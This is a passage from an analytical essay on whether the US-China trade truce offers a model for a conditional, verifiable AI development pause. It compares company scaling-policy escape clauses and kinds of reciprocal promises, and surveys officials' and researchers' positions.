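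Neither government responded to these complaints by reinstating the main suspended measures. They had already agreed in September to extend the truce by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and went ahead even though American officials thought China was falling short. China published its extension on 9 November, one day before the deadline. The new end date is 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The United States also extended its suspensions of the maritime measures and the affiliates rule, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

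The expiry date therefore required both governments to decide whether to continue, but neither had to prove compliance first. Renewing for two months instead of a year gave each an early chance to reconsider. However, a manufacturer can't easily plan a factory around a mineral supply that its government has secured for only two months.

On 16 November, a week after the extension, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The United States had not promised in Busan to refrain from new chip export restrictions, so it could add this one while keeping every suspension in the table. The truce is worth less to Beijing if Washington can replace the kind of pressure it suspends with another.

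Even so, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony about a week later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* still expect Beijing to respond to further American restrictions with its own. One of them, Guo Shan of Hutong Research, says the truce would not have been extended without the leaders' talks. But she also thinks Trump is less able to deliver what he promises since his party lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

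The truce probably survived partly because each side could hurt the other quickly. China refines about 91 percent of the world's rare earths used in magnets, and the United States controls access to technology that China wants. But both are using the truce to become less dependent on each other. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months, which seems far too optimistic. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own.

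If either country succeeds, the other's threat to restore its controls weakens, so a complying state can lose its protection even if nobody breaks the truce.

The truce is good evidence that Washington and Beijing can use timed and reciprocal terms, but weaker evidence that such terms would work for an AI halt. A state that reimposes a mineral ban regains its leverage almost at once, while one that restarts AI research may remain months behind its rival.

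### Conditions in company policies

AI companies face a similar problem on a smaller scale. A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the risks. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

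The new condition limits what Anthropic can lose by pausing. With a three-month lead, it could pause for three months and still be level with a rival moving at a steady speed. But the condition requires a significant lead, and close competition can prevent anyone from having one. If three companies within a few weeks of one another all adopted the same rule, none would have to pause, even if all three would be glad to stop together.

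OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

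This is an escape clause that a rival's conduct can trigger. Anyone can see a public release, so it may be detected quickly, but outsiders often cannot tell how good another company's safeguards are. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether to use the clause. If every company had one, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry, with each firm keeping its safeguards only slightly stronger than the weakest firm's. The clause protects a careful company's business but leaves the public bearing much of the added risk.

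On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier of AI. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he proposed independent safety evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between developers, and more international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that his company would match that commitment.

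The exchange resembles the first step of GRIT, Charles Osgood's plan for announced concessions that invite a reply. Anthropic could move first because it can keep developing models while outsiders evaluate them. The main risks are that an evaluator leaks secrets or delays a release, and ordinary confidentiality rules can reduce the risk of leaks. Persuading a competitor to match an actual pause would be harder, because the first company to pause could lose part of its lead with every month it waited.

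### "I will if you will" and "I will unless you do not"

These examples use two similar-sounding kinds of promise. A state that says "I will if you will" starts to hold back only once it knows its rival is doing so. A state that says "I will unless you do not" holds back from the start and stops if it learns that its rival isn't holding back. A state that does not know what its rival is doing therefore holds back only under the second kind of promise.

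| What the state knows | "I will if you will" | "I will unless you do not" |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is holding back | Holds back | Holds back |
| The rival is not holding back | Carries on | Carries on |
| It does not know | Carries on | Holds back |

The first promise carries little risk for the complying state, but two honest rivals may wait for each other forever. Under the second, both can start at once, but a secret cheater gains until the other side finds out and responds.

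Faster detection makes the second promise easier to give. With the payoffs used earlier, a state that would take a year to discover cheating needs at least a two-in-three chance that its rival is honest. If it would discover cheating after three months and could respond at once, it would lose 0.5 instead of 2, and a one-in-three chance would be enough.

The two promises also differ when an inspection is inconclusive. Suppose inspectors visit every declared data centre and find nothing forbidden, but cannot rule out a hidden one. A state that promised to hold back unless its rival cheated has no reason to stop holding back, but one that promised to hold back only if its rival complied can say that nobody has proved compliance. Negotiators can avoid that argument by agreeing beforehand how much evidence is enough.

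Some promises hold unless a rival behaves badly. President Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric nuclear tests was one, and OpenAI's framework keeps its safeguards in place on the same condition. Altman's pledge on evaluators is closer to a promise to act if the other side does, because it followed Anthropic's offer. The trade truce used both kinds of promise. Each side agreed to suspend its measures if the other did, and each can restore them if it decides the other has not kept its word.

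### What should the next step be?

Bessent has rejected an AI pause, saying "China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He believes American military power would count for little if China pulled far enough ahead in AI.

If he is right about China, his argument is strong against pausing alone but much weaker against a conditional pause, because the United States could offer to stop only if China also stopped and allowed agreed checks. If China refused, the United States would be about where it started. The offer could still be politically damaging, since domestic opponents might call it weak and Beijing might take it as a sign that American companies were in trouble.

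Some American politicians want to stop advanced AI development without making that conditional on China doing the same. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If China didn't follow, the United States would be exposed from the first day.

Beijing has not welcomed calls to slow down either. After Amodei's proposal, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development that benefits everyone. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back.

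Its suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China. If China accepted a mutual slowdown on those terms, it might stay behind for as long as the slowdown lasted. But Guo did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did, and Bessent did not say whether the United States would pause if China agreed to do the same.

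The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, welcomed the September dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". An agreement would need some way to confirm compliance. His objection could rule out a strong international inspectorate, but not necessarily inspections that the two countries ran themselves.

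Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favours parallel national measures, in which each government regulates its own companies without needing an agreement with the other. China already requires companies to put many public chatbots through a security review before release. If the United States adopted its own pre-release tests to protect Americans, it would keep most of that protection even if China's reviews were poor.

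Parallel measures suit rules that a country would want anyway. They are less suitable for a costly halt, since each government would have to trust the other to enforce it domestically. They could still help prepare for a halt, because both countries would gain inspectors, testing methods and records that a later agreement could use.

Researchers at the Brookings Institution in Washington have made the case for modest exchanges because the American and Chinese governments are likely to accept little more. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks, but considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sharing methods for testing models, or agreeing on who answers the incident channel, would then be a sensible start. If China took the American methods and gave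 nothing useful back, Washington could stop after the first exchange.

Under this approach, officials could hold friendly meetings for years while their companies raced. Even an honest exchange of testing methods would not stop either side from training a more dangerous model.

Chris McGuire, a former White House National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for mutual constraints. Binding both the United States and China could reduce the danger more than talks do, but it would also expose a complying state to larger losses and require much better checks. An American lead would give Washington some protection if China cheated, but it would also give Beijing a reason to refuse, because equal limits could preserve that lead. China might want access to better chips in return. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell it Nvidia's Blackwell chips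 in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but he has not publicly tied the offer to restraint in AI.
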